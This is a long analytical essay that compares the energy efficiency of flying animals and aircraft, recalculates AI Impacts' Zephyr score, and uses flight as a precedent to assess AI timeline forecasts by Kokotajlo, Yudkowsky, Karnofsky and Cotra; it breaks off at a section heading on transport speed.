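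| Monarch butterfly | Migrating insect | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Vickers Vimy | Bomber of the First World War | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | Model plane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel | 0.12 | 32 |
| Paramotor | Paraglider with a propeller on the pilot's back | 0.079 | 0.36 |
| Wright model B | Early aeroplane | 0.078 | 0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | First successful aeroplane | 0.042 | 0.13 |

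Animals came first on both measures, and *Flights of wonder*, the post that announced these results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won." Allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate, the albatross moved two to eight times as much mass as the 747 over a given distance on the same energy. On distance alone, the monarch beat the best machine, the model plane, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

The monarch's huge lead comes mostly from its small size. One kilojoule, the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, takes a monarch at least 100 kilometres and a 747 about two millimetres. But a fully loaded 747 weighs as much as 660 million monarchs. If we multiply each distance by the mass moved, the 747's result is about three times the monarch's.

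The monarch's score is also very uncertain. The low estimate in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that the butterfly soars on air currents for half of its flying time, and the high one assumes 85%. The group calls its figures very rough and its information incomplete and confusing. Even without soaring, a monarch covers about 140,000 m/kJ by the group's estimates, more than 4,000 times as far as the model plane. But without soaring, its score on the measure that includes mass drops to about 0.09, close to that of the Wright model B.

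The next table adds mass and speed to the comparison of the 747 with the albatross. The masses come from AI Impacts, and the speed for the 747 is an assumed cruising speed of about 900 km/h.

| Measure | Which is ahead | By a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest mass in the air | Boeing 747-400 | 31,000 |
| Speed over the ground | Boeing 747-400 | 20 |
| Mass × distance per unit of energy | Wandering albatross | 3.6 |
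| Distance per unit of energy | Wandering albatross | 110,000 |

Airlines care most about the first two rows and about cost, so they have good reason to prefer the 747. But anyone who infers from this comparison how far machines will outperform minds has to say which row is the best analogy for thinking.

AI Impacts considers its study weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could achieve. The sample is small, and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized for energy efficiency alone. An albatross has to feed and breed as well as fly, and the pedal-powered aircraft had to carry a person.

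### The solar aeroplane that changed the verdict

In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft with a wingspan of 25 metres and a mass of about 75 kg. The group scored it at 111.7 kg·m/J for mass times distance per joule, about fifty times the albatross's score, and concluded that on this measure "engineers beat evolution". The monarch butterfly still travelled farther per joule, but its lead fell to a factor of about 200.

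AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) calculates the aircraft's efficiency from its battery capacity and flight distance. The aircraft carries 24 kg of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 10.4 kilowatt-hours (37,600 kilojoules) in total. It flew 56,000 km. Dividing the distance by the energy gives 1,490 m/kJ, and multiplying by the aircraft's mass of 75 kg gives 111.7 kg·m/J.

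This score wrongly counts one battery charge for the whole flight. The Zephyr recharges its batteries from the sun every day and drains them every night (Unmanned Systems Technology, *HAPS Aircraft Sets 67-Day Continuous Flight Record Powered by Amprius Batteries*, 2025). To correct it, we need to know how many nights the aircraft flew.

AI Impacts gives the length of the Zephyr's 2022 flight as 26 days, but its source, the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), gives 64. The aircraft took off on 15 June, came down on 18 August and covered more than 30,000 nautical miles (about 56,000 km). The Army mentions "just under 26 days" as the previous record, which was the length of the Zephyr's 2018 flight. *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025), from the aircraft's maker, AALTO, also gives 64 days for the 2022 flight. AI Impacts had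 the right distance, and the wrong duration didn't affect its score because its method leaves duration out.

If the Zephyr used one full battery charge a night for 64 nights, its score would fall from 111.7 to about 1.7 kg·m/J. With 26 charges, it would be about 4.3, still ahead of the albatross. The 1.7 is a recalculation from published figures, not a result from AI Impacts or Airbus, and it could be too high or too low. It omits the solar power that the motors use by day. If the motors used as much energy by day as by night, the score would halve to about 0.9. If the aircraft drained only half of each charge, the score would double to about 3.5. The battery figures also describe the aircraft as it flew in 2018, and its makers later changed some of the equipment.

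The albatross scores between 1.4 and 3.0, so the corrected figures show no clear winner. On distance alone, the Zephyr drops to about 23 m/kJ, behind the model plane. The monarch then leads the best machine by the same margin as in 2020.

A formula from the University of British Columbia's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* confirms that 111.7 is far too high. An aircraft's glide ratio, r, is the distance it glides forward for each metre of height it loses. When an aircraft of mass m glides down through a height h, it travels forward a distance of rh and loses mgh of energy, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Its mass times distance per unit of energy is therefore (m × rh) ÷ mgh, or r/g.

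An airliner with a glide ratio of 20 could therefore score at most about 2.0 in still air. The 747 scores 0.61 because its engines waste most of the energy in the fuel. A score of 111.7 would require a glide ratio of about 1,100, which means the aircraft would glide more than a kilometre for each metre it sank. The corrected score of 1.7 would require a ratio of about 17 if the motors wasted no energy, and somewhat more in practice.

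One could defend the published score by arguing that AI Impacts also left out the energy that the animals got from the air, so sunlight should not count either. The albatross does get a lot of help from the wind. According to *New research unlocks clues about the iconic flight of the wandering albatross* (2022), it extracts energy by climbing while it faces upwind and descending while it faces downwind. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, calculated the bird's score by dividing its average speed over the ground, 12 metres a second, by the rate at which its body uses energy, about 50 watts. This calculation leaves out the energy from the wind. In still air, a score of 2.2 would require a glide ratio of about 22 even if the bird's muscles wasted nothing, and muscles lose most of their energy as heat.

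But the study counts the albatross's food for every day of flight and the Zephyr's electricity for only one night. If we counted only the first day's food of an albatross that flew for 64 days, the bird would score about 140 and beat the Zephyr again. If we don't count sunlight, the Zephyr's score has no upper limit, because every extra day in the air adds distance without adding to the energy counted. In 2025 a Zephyr stayed up for more than 67 days. Under the published method, a longer flight can raise the score even if the aircraft is no more efficient.

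The correction also restores support for an argument that AI Impacts dropped when it added the Zephyr. In 2020 the group noticed that all its scores for mass times distance were within a factor of a hundred of each other, and took this as some evidence that trying harder would not easily produce a much better flyer. The Zephyr's corrected score of 1.7 is within that range. The range may be narrow because, under the formula, a better score requires either a flatter glide or less wasted energy. A 747 whose engines wasted no energy would score only about three times higher. On this measure, physics limits how far any flying machine can outperform a bird in still air.

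### The bicycle and the road

Steve Jobs, a co-founder of Apple, used a comparison of this kind to explain what computers are for, calling the computer "a bicycle of the mind". In an interview with WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, he recalled an article that ranked species by the energy they used to travel. The condor came first, and humans came about a third of the way down. Somebody then tested a human on a bicycle, who "blew away the Condor".

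Jobs seems to have had in mind the comparison in Wilson's *Scientific American* article *Bicycle Technology* (1973). It did not include the condor, as *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* (2022) points out, but Jobs was right about the bicycle. A walker uses about 0.75 calories to move each gram of body weight one kilometre, which is less efficient than a horse, a salmon or a jet airliner. A cyclist uses about 0.15 calories and travels three or four times as fast. Wilson ranked the cyclist "No. 1 among moving creatures and machines".

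In the flight study's units, the walker scores about 0.32 kg·m/J and the cyclist about 1.6, which is higher than every aircraft in the 2020 table. But the albatross averages 2.2, so the cyclist's first place depended on which animals Wilson included in his chart. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature’s Most Efficient Traveler*, an updated version of the chart, more modestly places cyclists among the most efficient travellers on land and roughly level with the trend for swimming animals.

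The updated chart also plots energy use against body weight, which makes the comparison fairer. Small land animals use more energy per gram than large ones, partly because short legs cover less ground with each step. A machine may therefore beat a mouse on this measure only because it is bigger. The physiologist Schmidt-Nielsen (1972) had already listed size, distance and speed among the factors to consider when comparing the energy used in swimming, flying and running.

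The bicycle is a useful case because it has no engine. Walking and cycling use the same leg muscles, so the fivefold energy saving must come from how the bicycle uses them. Wilson explains that muscles consume energy whenever they are tense, even if nothing moves. A walker's legs have to hold the body up, lift it slightly at each step, and speed up and slow down as they swing. A cyclist sits on a saddle, and the pedals turn the push of the legs into smooth rotation. The bicycle therefore saves energy by avoiding a specific limitation of walking, and an argument by analogy needs this sort of causal explanation.

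A bicycle still needs a rider, just as a bulldozer needs a driver. Steve Jobs likewise described computers as tools that amplify human abilities.

The cyclist's efficiency also depends on the road. Wilson notes that a bicycle wheel meets very little resistance "on a smooth surface". In *Energy And Equity* (1978), the social critic Ivan Illich used the same figure of 0.15 calories to argue for bicycles over cars, and he specified a "flat road". He also counted the public works that bicycles need as part of their cost, though he thought them cheap compared with the infrastructure for fast traffic. A person on foot does better than a cyclist on sand, in a bog or up a flight of stairs. The wheel and the road therefore outperform legs together, and the road may take far more work to build than the wheel.

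People have even given up the wheel where an animal suited the setting better. The historian Richard Bulliet argued in *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) that pack camels displaced carts across much of the Middle East and North Africa in late antiquity. People there had used wheeled vehicles for thousands of years. He thought they switched because camels carried goods more cheaply and needed neither paved roads nor wood for building carts. Carts remained rare in the region for more than a thousand years.

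AI's equivalent of the road is whatever people must prepare before a system works well, such as tidy records or written rules. A system that outperforms people after this preparation may do worse than they do without it, so whether it is worth using depends partly on what the preparation costs.

### How close animals come to the best design

How far a machine can outperform an organ depends partly on how much room for improvement evolution left. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this for the outlines of birds' wings in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*. They collected 1,139 outlines of fully spread wings from 36 of the 41 living orders of birds. From these they generated a grid of 506 hypothetical outlines, including shapes up to 20% beyond the natural range, and discarded 75 that crossed over themselves.

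The team then calculated how well each remaining shape should perform on four measures. One was aspect ratio, the square of the wing's length divided by its area, because long, thin wings reduce the energy needed to travel. The others were the distribution of area along the wing, which affects how tightly a bird can turn, the wing's ability to start a sudden manoeuvre, and the angle of the tip, which trades lift against drag. The team found the best shapes before checking where real wings fell among them, so they did not have to assume that any real wing was already optimal.

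Hummingbird wings have nearly the best outline for the combination of measures that suits hovering. The wings of birds that catch insects in the air, such as swifts and swallows, were on average more than 90% similar to the best shape for their way of flying. But the wings of many birds, mostly songbirds and their relatives, were not optimal on any measure or combination the team tested. "Good enough is good enough when it comes to flight," Walters said in a statement quoted in Nautilus' *Most Bird Wings Aren't Optimized for Flight* (2026).

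Albatrosses and other birds that soar over the sea were only about 65% similar to the best shape for travelling with little energy. The albatross is the most efficient animal in the flight study, so a flyer of its kind may be able to be even more efficient. The extinct seabird *Pelagornis sandersi* probably came closer to the best shape. Its aspect ratio was about 13, compared with 13.8 for the theoretical best.

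Walters and colleagues suggest why albatrosses have not gone further. Very long wings make it hard to take off and land without wind, and an albatross must land to nest. Such birds also need to turn often to use the wind, but this does not fully explain the gap, because even a shape that balances low drag against manoeuvrability would not match theirs. An engineer can avoid the problem of take-off and landing by giving the aircraft a runway or a launch crew, much as road builders provide roads for wheels.

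The percentages measure shape, so 65% does not mean that an albatross wastes a third of its energy. The team compared flat outlines, with differences in size removed, and did not study how the wings move or fold. Their method also underrates birds such as condors, whose separated wingtip feathers reduce drag in a way the outline does not fully capture.

The results fit the prediction of the critic in the online debate, who expected animals to be hardest to beat at tasks for which natural selection had strongly shaped them. Birds that fly in the most demanding ways tended to have the wings best suited to that kind of flight. Other birds kept wing shapes that were only adequate, which leaves more room for a better design.

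### How long engineers take to catch up

AI Impacts meant flight to be one of many comparisons. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems that engineers and evolution have both faced, among them swimming, storing energy, detecting sound, pumping blood and sticking to surfaces. For each problem the group planned to ask:

1. How long do engineers take to reach half the performance of evolution's best design, then to match it, double it, triple it and so on?
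2. What does the curve of their progress look like around the point where they first match evolution?
3. How efficiently do the first matching machines use energy or mass, compared with evolution's best designs?
4. After matching evolution's absolute performance, how long do engineers take to find a more efficient solution?
5. How similar in design are the first equally good machines to the organisms they match?

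The group planned to look for patterns in the answers and apply them to natural and artificial intelligence. The more the answers agreed across problems, the more confidently the group would expect AI to follow the same pattern.

The group has not published those answers. Its page still lists the project as in progress, with no results. The case studies that followed are about flight, and they score each machine but do not track how the scores change over time.

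Dating the scores partly answers the first question, though the answer depends on the animal. On mass times distance per unit of energy, the Wright Flyer of 1903 scored about a fifth as high as the monarch butterfly. The Vickers Vimy, the type that made the first non-stop Atlantic crossing in 1919, reached about four-fifths of the monarch's score. The P-51 Mustang, which first flew in 1940, passed the monarch, and by the late 1980s the A320 had more than doubled the monarch's score. If the central estimates are right, engineers took at most about 37 years after the Wright Flyer to match the monarch and about 85 to double its score.

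Progress looks much slower when measured against the albatross. The Wright Flyer's score was about one-fiftieth of the bird's, and the 747-400's, in the late 1980s, was little more than a quarter of it. The corrected figure for the Zephyr suggests that engineers may have roughly matched the albatross by 2022, almost 120 years after the Wright Flyer. These intervals are rough. The estimates for the animals span wide ranges, and the aircraft were not chosen as the most efficient of their time, so engineers may have reached each mark earlier.

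A machine can outperform animals at a task long before it matches their efficiency. The first successful aeroplane, the Wright Flyer, carried a man, which is a heavier load than any living bird can lift. Engineers took more than a century to match the best bird's efficiency, if they have matched it at all. AI could follow a similar course, first doing a mental task as well as a person while using far more than the brain's 20 watts, and becoming comparably efficient much later or never. Forecasts of when machines will match minds therefore have to specify whether matching includes energy efficiency.

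## Flight as a precedent for dating AI

The first aeroplanes used energy much less efficiently than birds, but their engines were about as powerful for their weight as a bird's flight muscles. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that somebody in the late 1800s could have used this comparison to forecast when people would fly. A forecaster using this method picks a measure on which machines are improving, estimates when they will reach biological parity (the level of the corresponding organism), and expects the new ability to arrive soon afterwards. For flight the measure is engine power per kilogram, and for AI it is usually computation.

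### One debate in two centuries

Kokotajlo wrote the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He invents two debaters, Shorty and Longs, named for how long they expect the technology to take. They have the same argument in two columns, one about AI today and one about flying machines in the late 1800s.

Shorty argues that because human brains are giant neural networks, people should be able to build human-level AI by making giant artificial ones. He applies the same reasoning to flight, arguing that people should be able to build winged machines that paddle through the air as birds do.

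Longs answers by listing differences. Brains probably do not learn by backpropagation, which trains artificial networks by tracing errors back through them. They may depend on chemistry that a connection diagram omits, and they can grow new neurons. Likewise, birds flap their wings, while the planned flying machines have propellers and fixed wings. Flight may depend on how air seeps between the feathers, and birds can grow new feathers.

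Shorty thinks only a few variables matter: network size and training time for AI, and engine power and weight for flight. On this view, once engines produce more power per kilogram than bird muscle, a flying machine should be possible in principle, and working out the details should take no more than a few years. Longs doubts that anyone knows what the key variables are. People in the late 1800s could not explain how birds soar without flapping or how they steer, just as people today cannot explain how brains learn from so little data.

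The dialogue is effective because Longs is right about the birds but wrong about how long flight will take. To support Shorty's side with data, Kokotajlo hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of engines, mainly from before 1910. The resulting graph shows engine power per kilogram rising over time, with powered flight arriving at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented tirelessly. He concludes that this explains why they were the ones to invent the aeroplane, but that engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

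Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo expects that sources would have mentioned any engine far ahead of its time. Many of the points for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, and he guesses that the engine made up about half of that weight. The two highest of these points need no correction.

The level for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo argues that doubling or halving it would leave the graph looking basically the same, but the change could still matter to someone trying to date when engines matched birds. If engines doubled their power per kilogram every ten years, for example, a bird figure that was off by a factor of two would shift that date by a decade.

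### Why a complicated brain proves little

Kokotajlo mainly disputes a common argument that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, must be far off. People who make this argument point to some property of the brain that seems important, that evolution took a long time to produce, and that nobody knows how to give a machine. They conclude that transformative AI will take a long time too.

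His reply is to ask what the brain would look like if such AI were easy to build. Suppose that a simple network would do, provided it were ten times the size of a brain and trained for ten times as long. Evolution would still have had reasons to produce the small, intricate brain that we have:

- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder.
- A childhood ten times longer would give the animal many more chances to die before it reproduced, so it pays to build in some behaviour as instinct.
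- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds clever refinements at little extra cost.
- A highly capable brain without instincts might not care about reproducing, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to direct behaviour and not to make it more intelligent.

Evolved organisms also tend to be hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. For example, engineers built aeroplanes before anyone had a full theory of flapping flight.

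Suppose the brain is 99% likely to be complicated if transformative AI is hard to build, and 95% likely if it is easy. Observing that the brain is complicated then multiplies the odds that AI is hard by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a probability of 50% to about 51%. For this reason, Kokotajlo calls the brain's complexity "almost zero evidence" of difficulty.

Some facts about the brain may still be relevant. Kokotajlo says that an objector who cites a property of the brain must show both that transformative AI needs it and that researchers will not work out how to supply it soon after their networks are large enough and train for long enough. He thinks this may be possible for data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, and sketches the argument. In his sketch, an AI that runs a corporation or leads an army cannot practise millions of times, because its mistakes would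 be expensive and the world would change before it had learned. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks need fewer examples, but even networks a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than present ones might be less data-efficient than humans.

He considered this a good argument but was not persuaded, partly because he had not checked its claims. He also suspected that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and the Wrights solved control within a few years.

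Language models have so far resembled aeroplanes in this respect. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading day and night for thirty years at 250 words a minute would read about four billion words. The model was useful despite learning from so much more text. But writing passable text is a much smaller task than managing a company, so the objection could still hold for the tasks Kokotajlo had in mind.

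### What a single case can support

Kokotajlo calls the example of birds and planes "weak evidence" about when AI will arrive. He would like a study of other cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. If flight proved typical, he would count that as strong evidence that AI will arrive soon.

He also chose the measure knowing when flight had happened. He began the essay with a hunch that power per kilogram was the key variable, looked up the Wright Flyer's engine halfway through the first draft, and commissioned the graph later. He counts this as two successful predictions "in some sense". This was a fair test of his hunch, and to his credit he reports the order of events, but a forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose the measure without knowing the answer. A forecaster who chose energy efficiency and used the albatross as the standard would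 have been wrong by more than a century.

A match can easily arise by chance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose machines reach parity on ten plausible measures at random dates spread over 200 years. Each date has a 5% chance of falling within five years of 1903, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Power per kilogram is still a better choice than most, because physics determines how much of it an aircraft needs to fly. An aircraft gliding at v metres a second with a glide ratio of r sinks at v/r metres a second. To stay level, it needs gv/r watts for each kilogram of its total weight, where g is 9.8 m/s², plus whatever the engine and propeller waste. At 14 metres a second with a glide ratio of 7, it needs about 20 watts per kilogram before those losses.

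Wing design mattered because, by the same formula, doubling the glide ratio halves the power needed. Flying slowly reduces it further. At 5 metres a second with a glide ratio of 30, an aircraft needs less than 2 watts per kilogram, which is why a man could pedal the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel in 1979. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, human muscle produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. Flight therefore never strictly required matching birds' power per kilogram, and better designs and lighter materials later made much weaker engines sufficient.

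A powerful engine was not enough either. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed about 95 kilograms. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, so Langley had nearly four times as much power per kilogram. His aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had better control and had tested their wings in a wind tunnel. Still, the two teams tested full-sized, piloted machines within weeks of each other, which fits Kokotajlo's narrower claim that engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived.

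Kokotajlo expects further improvement in the key variables to make design easier. He does not think that making a bad design bigger will make it work, and he notes that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. But he suggested that a crude craft with such engines, rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity would fly. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep the craft steady, so even this brute-force example needed more thought about control.

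In AI, more computation plays the role of a better engine. Larger networks trained for longer perform better, but there is no formula like gv/r for calculating how much computation a human-level mind requires. Forecasters therefore use the brain as the standard, although the Gossamer Albatross suggests that a good design may need less computation than the brain uses.

### A lifetime of computation

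Shorty's milestone for AI is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Forecasters often reduce this to the human-lifetime anchor, the amount of computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A mid-range estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds).

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post that looks back at these forecasts. The research institute Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, or twenty times the anchor. If the estimate for the brain is right, the computation used to train AI passed that of a human upbringing between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

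But estimates of the brain's computation vary widely. Hans Moravec estimated 10^13 operations a second, based on what the retina does, and Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10^16. The table shows how the date of parity changes with the choice of estimate. It assumes that the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI's data, so a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years. The dates are rough extrapolations from GPT-4.

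| Brain's operations per second | Total over 30 years | Approximate date of parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec) | 10^22 | 2017 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2021 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10^25 | 2023 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 2024 |

The highest estimate for the brain is ten thousand times the lowest, but the dates differ by only seven years because computation grew so fast. Assuming an upbringing of 18 years instead of 30 brings parity forward by only about five months. If computation grew a thousandfold per decade, roughly what Moravec expected of computers, the same range of brain estimates would spread the dates over about 13 years.

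A seven-year gap between the possible dates of parity is still too wide to test the analogy with flight cleanly. Shorty allowed a few years after parity for working out the details. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described human-level AI as not yet invented. Moravec's figure for the brain puts parity almost nine years before that, so Shorty's few years would have run out. A figure of 10^17 puts parity less than two years before, so the forecast would still be open.

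The milestone is also vague because Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, and a total number of operations does not separate them. Training a network a thousandth the size of the brain on a thousand times as many examples takes about as much computation as training a brain-sized network. GPT-4 could therefore pass the human-lifetime anchor without being nearly as large as a brain, and whether AI has reached Shorty's milestone depends on which of the two quantities matters.

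### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that forecasters should ignore such comparisons. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Yudkowsky presents his argument as imagined conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988.

In Yudkowsky's account, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay disputed that Moravec expected AI so soon, quoting his book *Mind Children*. He expected $10 million supercomputers to have the necessary power before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. He also predicted "human equivalence in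 40 years", which would be 2028. On their reading, Moravec was right about the hardware, and his AI forecast has not failed because its date has not yet come.

Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001 and expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2023. Yudkowsky describes somebody who, in about 2006, estimated the computation done by all the brains that evolved before humans. The total was about 10^43 operations, which suggested that human-level AI was very far away. Yudkowsky thinks that using a different biological quantity does not fix the method. He admits that in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass people.

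Yudkowsky's main argument is that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Parity forecasts estimate the available computing power. Nobody has a good graph of the growth in knowledge, and almost nothing is known about how much computing power a mind requires, except that the requirement falls as knowledge grows. The Gossamer Albatross illustrates this point, because its designers knew enough to make it fly on a much weaker source of power than a bird's muscles. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could also build a mind that uses less computation than a brain.

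He applies the method to the brain's 20 watts of power to show that comparing resources can also justify absurd forecasts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find comparisons of computation more convincing only because they know less about that difference.

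Yudkowsky distinguishes between foreseeing a technology and predicting when it will arrive. He notes that people foresaw heavier-than-air flight, but some said two years beforehand that it was fifty years away, and others had announced it decades too early. He accepts that people will eventually build human-level AI but objects to the dates predicted for it.

### Replies to the objection

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this forecasting work, replied within weeks. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power, its power use were approaching the brain's, it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and there were no better measure. He thinks computation does meet conditions of this kind.

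Yudkowsky argues that if matching a brain's computation were nearly enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of Moravec's day should have matched the vision and agility of spiders. But Karnofsky thinks AI began to look insect-like at roughly the expected level of computation. Neither gives a measurement that would settle the question. Comparing machines with small-brained animals would be a good test of parity forecasting because it would provide several cases.

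In his other reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky accepts that the estimates have most of the weaknesses critics have found, but he still values them as limits. If a known method would produce human-level AI at some cost, somebody should manage it by that method or a cheaper one once they can afford it. The estimated date is therefore a rough latest date, and new discoveries can only bring it forward.

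Yudkowsky answers that a limit of this kind holds only if the known method can work at all. In 2021 he suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not much above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Astral Codex Ten reported that the trends linking more computation to better performance had mostly held by 2026. This favours Karnofsky's view, but nobody had yet shown that the trends lead all the way to human-level AI.

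Forecasts have also varied more than Yudkowsky suggests. He cites a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Moravec's forecast was 22 or 40 years ahead, depending on the reading, and Kurzweil's forecast for the $1,000 computer was 22 years ahead. Karnofsky also thinks that a forecast of 2010 to 2020, made in 1988 with no known way to build the technology, looks impressively good if human-level AI arrives by about 2060. Most people at the time would have dismissed the subject. This standard is generous, since a forecast that is off by forty years would be useless for most plans, but it is fair to compare a forecaster with the alternatives at the time.

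Chess offers some evidence about how much knowledge matters relative to hardware. One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* compared Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a much later program. With better algorithms, a program could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computation. Better hardware cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of a thousand. But algorithms mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old ones could hardly reach it with any amount of hardware. A forecast that tracks only hardware can therefore work for a while, then fail when progress needs a new idea.

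### The 2020 report and how it fared

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed forecast of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a nearly 80% chance by the end of the century.

Cotra combined several biological guesses at the training computation required, from a human lifetime up to the whole of evolution, giving them different weights rather than relying on a single point of parity. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow from trends in the price of computing, company spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms count as extra "effective" computation, because halving the operations a program needs has the same effect as doubling the computer's speed. Her model therefore included the growth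 of knowledge that Yudkowsky said parity forecasts leave out, though he doubted that anyone could capture it with a steady rate.

By 2026 her central date looked too late. Cotra had moved it to 2040 by 2022, and an Astral Codex Ten post puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The post draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who graded a later version of the model and checked its assumptions against Epoch AI's measurements. Tom Davidson had developed that version, adding the effect of AI on AI research.

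The forecasters had predicted spending and the price of computing fairly well, but they greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Together with faster growth in computation, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

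Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed it would halve only every two to three years, because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test. But even the study's rate is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that measured progress depends on the difficulty of the task. Matching the 2012 program had become easy, with few large savings left to find, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve.

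The error in the growth rate matters because it compounds. Suppose AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective computation, the gap mentioned in Astral Codex Ten. At 3.6-fold growth a year that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12. At the slower rate, Cotra's estimate of the computation required would have to fall by a factor of more than 300,000 to bring the date forward by the same ten years. The forecast was far more sensitive to the growth rate than to the strange biological guesses that critics had spent much of their effort on, such as the computation of every nematode worm in history.

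We can't draw a comparable lesson from flight, because Kokotajlo's graph shows when engines reached parity but not whether anyone could have predicted how fast they would improve. A forecaster in 1880 would have needed to know that rate as well as the right measure.

Cotra's error partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky had said that knowledge was the quantity forecasters could not graph, and it was the one Cotra got most wrong. He also expected human-level AI well before 2050, because he thought researchers would find a better method if the current one were too slow. Astral Codex Ten credits that reasoning but notes that no wholly new method had appeared by 2026, and that progress had been smooth enough to measure. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its estimate moved to about 2030. The forecasting method might therefore have given much better dates with better inputs,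 although the people correcting it already knew how the first five years had gone.

Nobody can yet say whether 2030 is right. The retrospectives of 2025 and 2026 could check Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms against what happened, but they could compare her date only with newer forecasts. Those forecasts come from people who watched the same progress and often read the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

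## How fast transport and other technologies improved

Anyone who expects AI to improve exponentially because of what happened with vehicles assumes that vehicles improved exponentially. Whether they seem to have done so depends heavily on the years one looks at.

If a cart in 3500 BC moved at 5 km/h, an airliner flying at about 900 km/h in 1958 was 180 times as fast. That is seven and a half doublings in nearly 5,500 years, an average of one about every 730 years. *Moore's Curse*, an article by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum, starts in 1900, when large ocean liners carried intercontinental travellers at about 35 km/h. In 1958 the Boeing 707 carried them at 885 km/h, so speed had doubled about every 12 years.

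Neither figure shows that the growth was exponential, because any two points give an average doubling time, whatever happened between them. Airliner speed has hardly risen since 1958, and the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707. If the growth rate of 1900–1958 had continued until 2026, airliners would now fly at nearly 40,000 km/h, faster than a spacecraft in low orbit, which moves at about 28,000 km/h.

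### Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed

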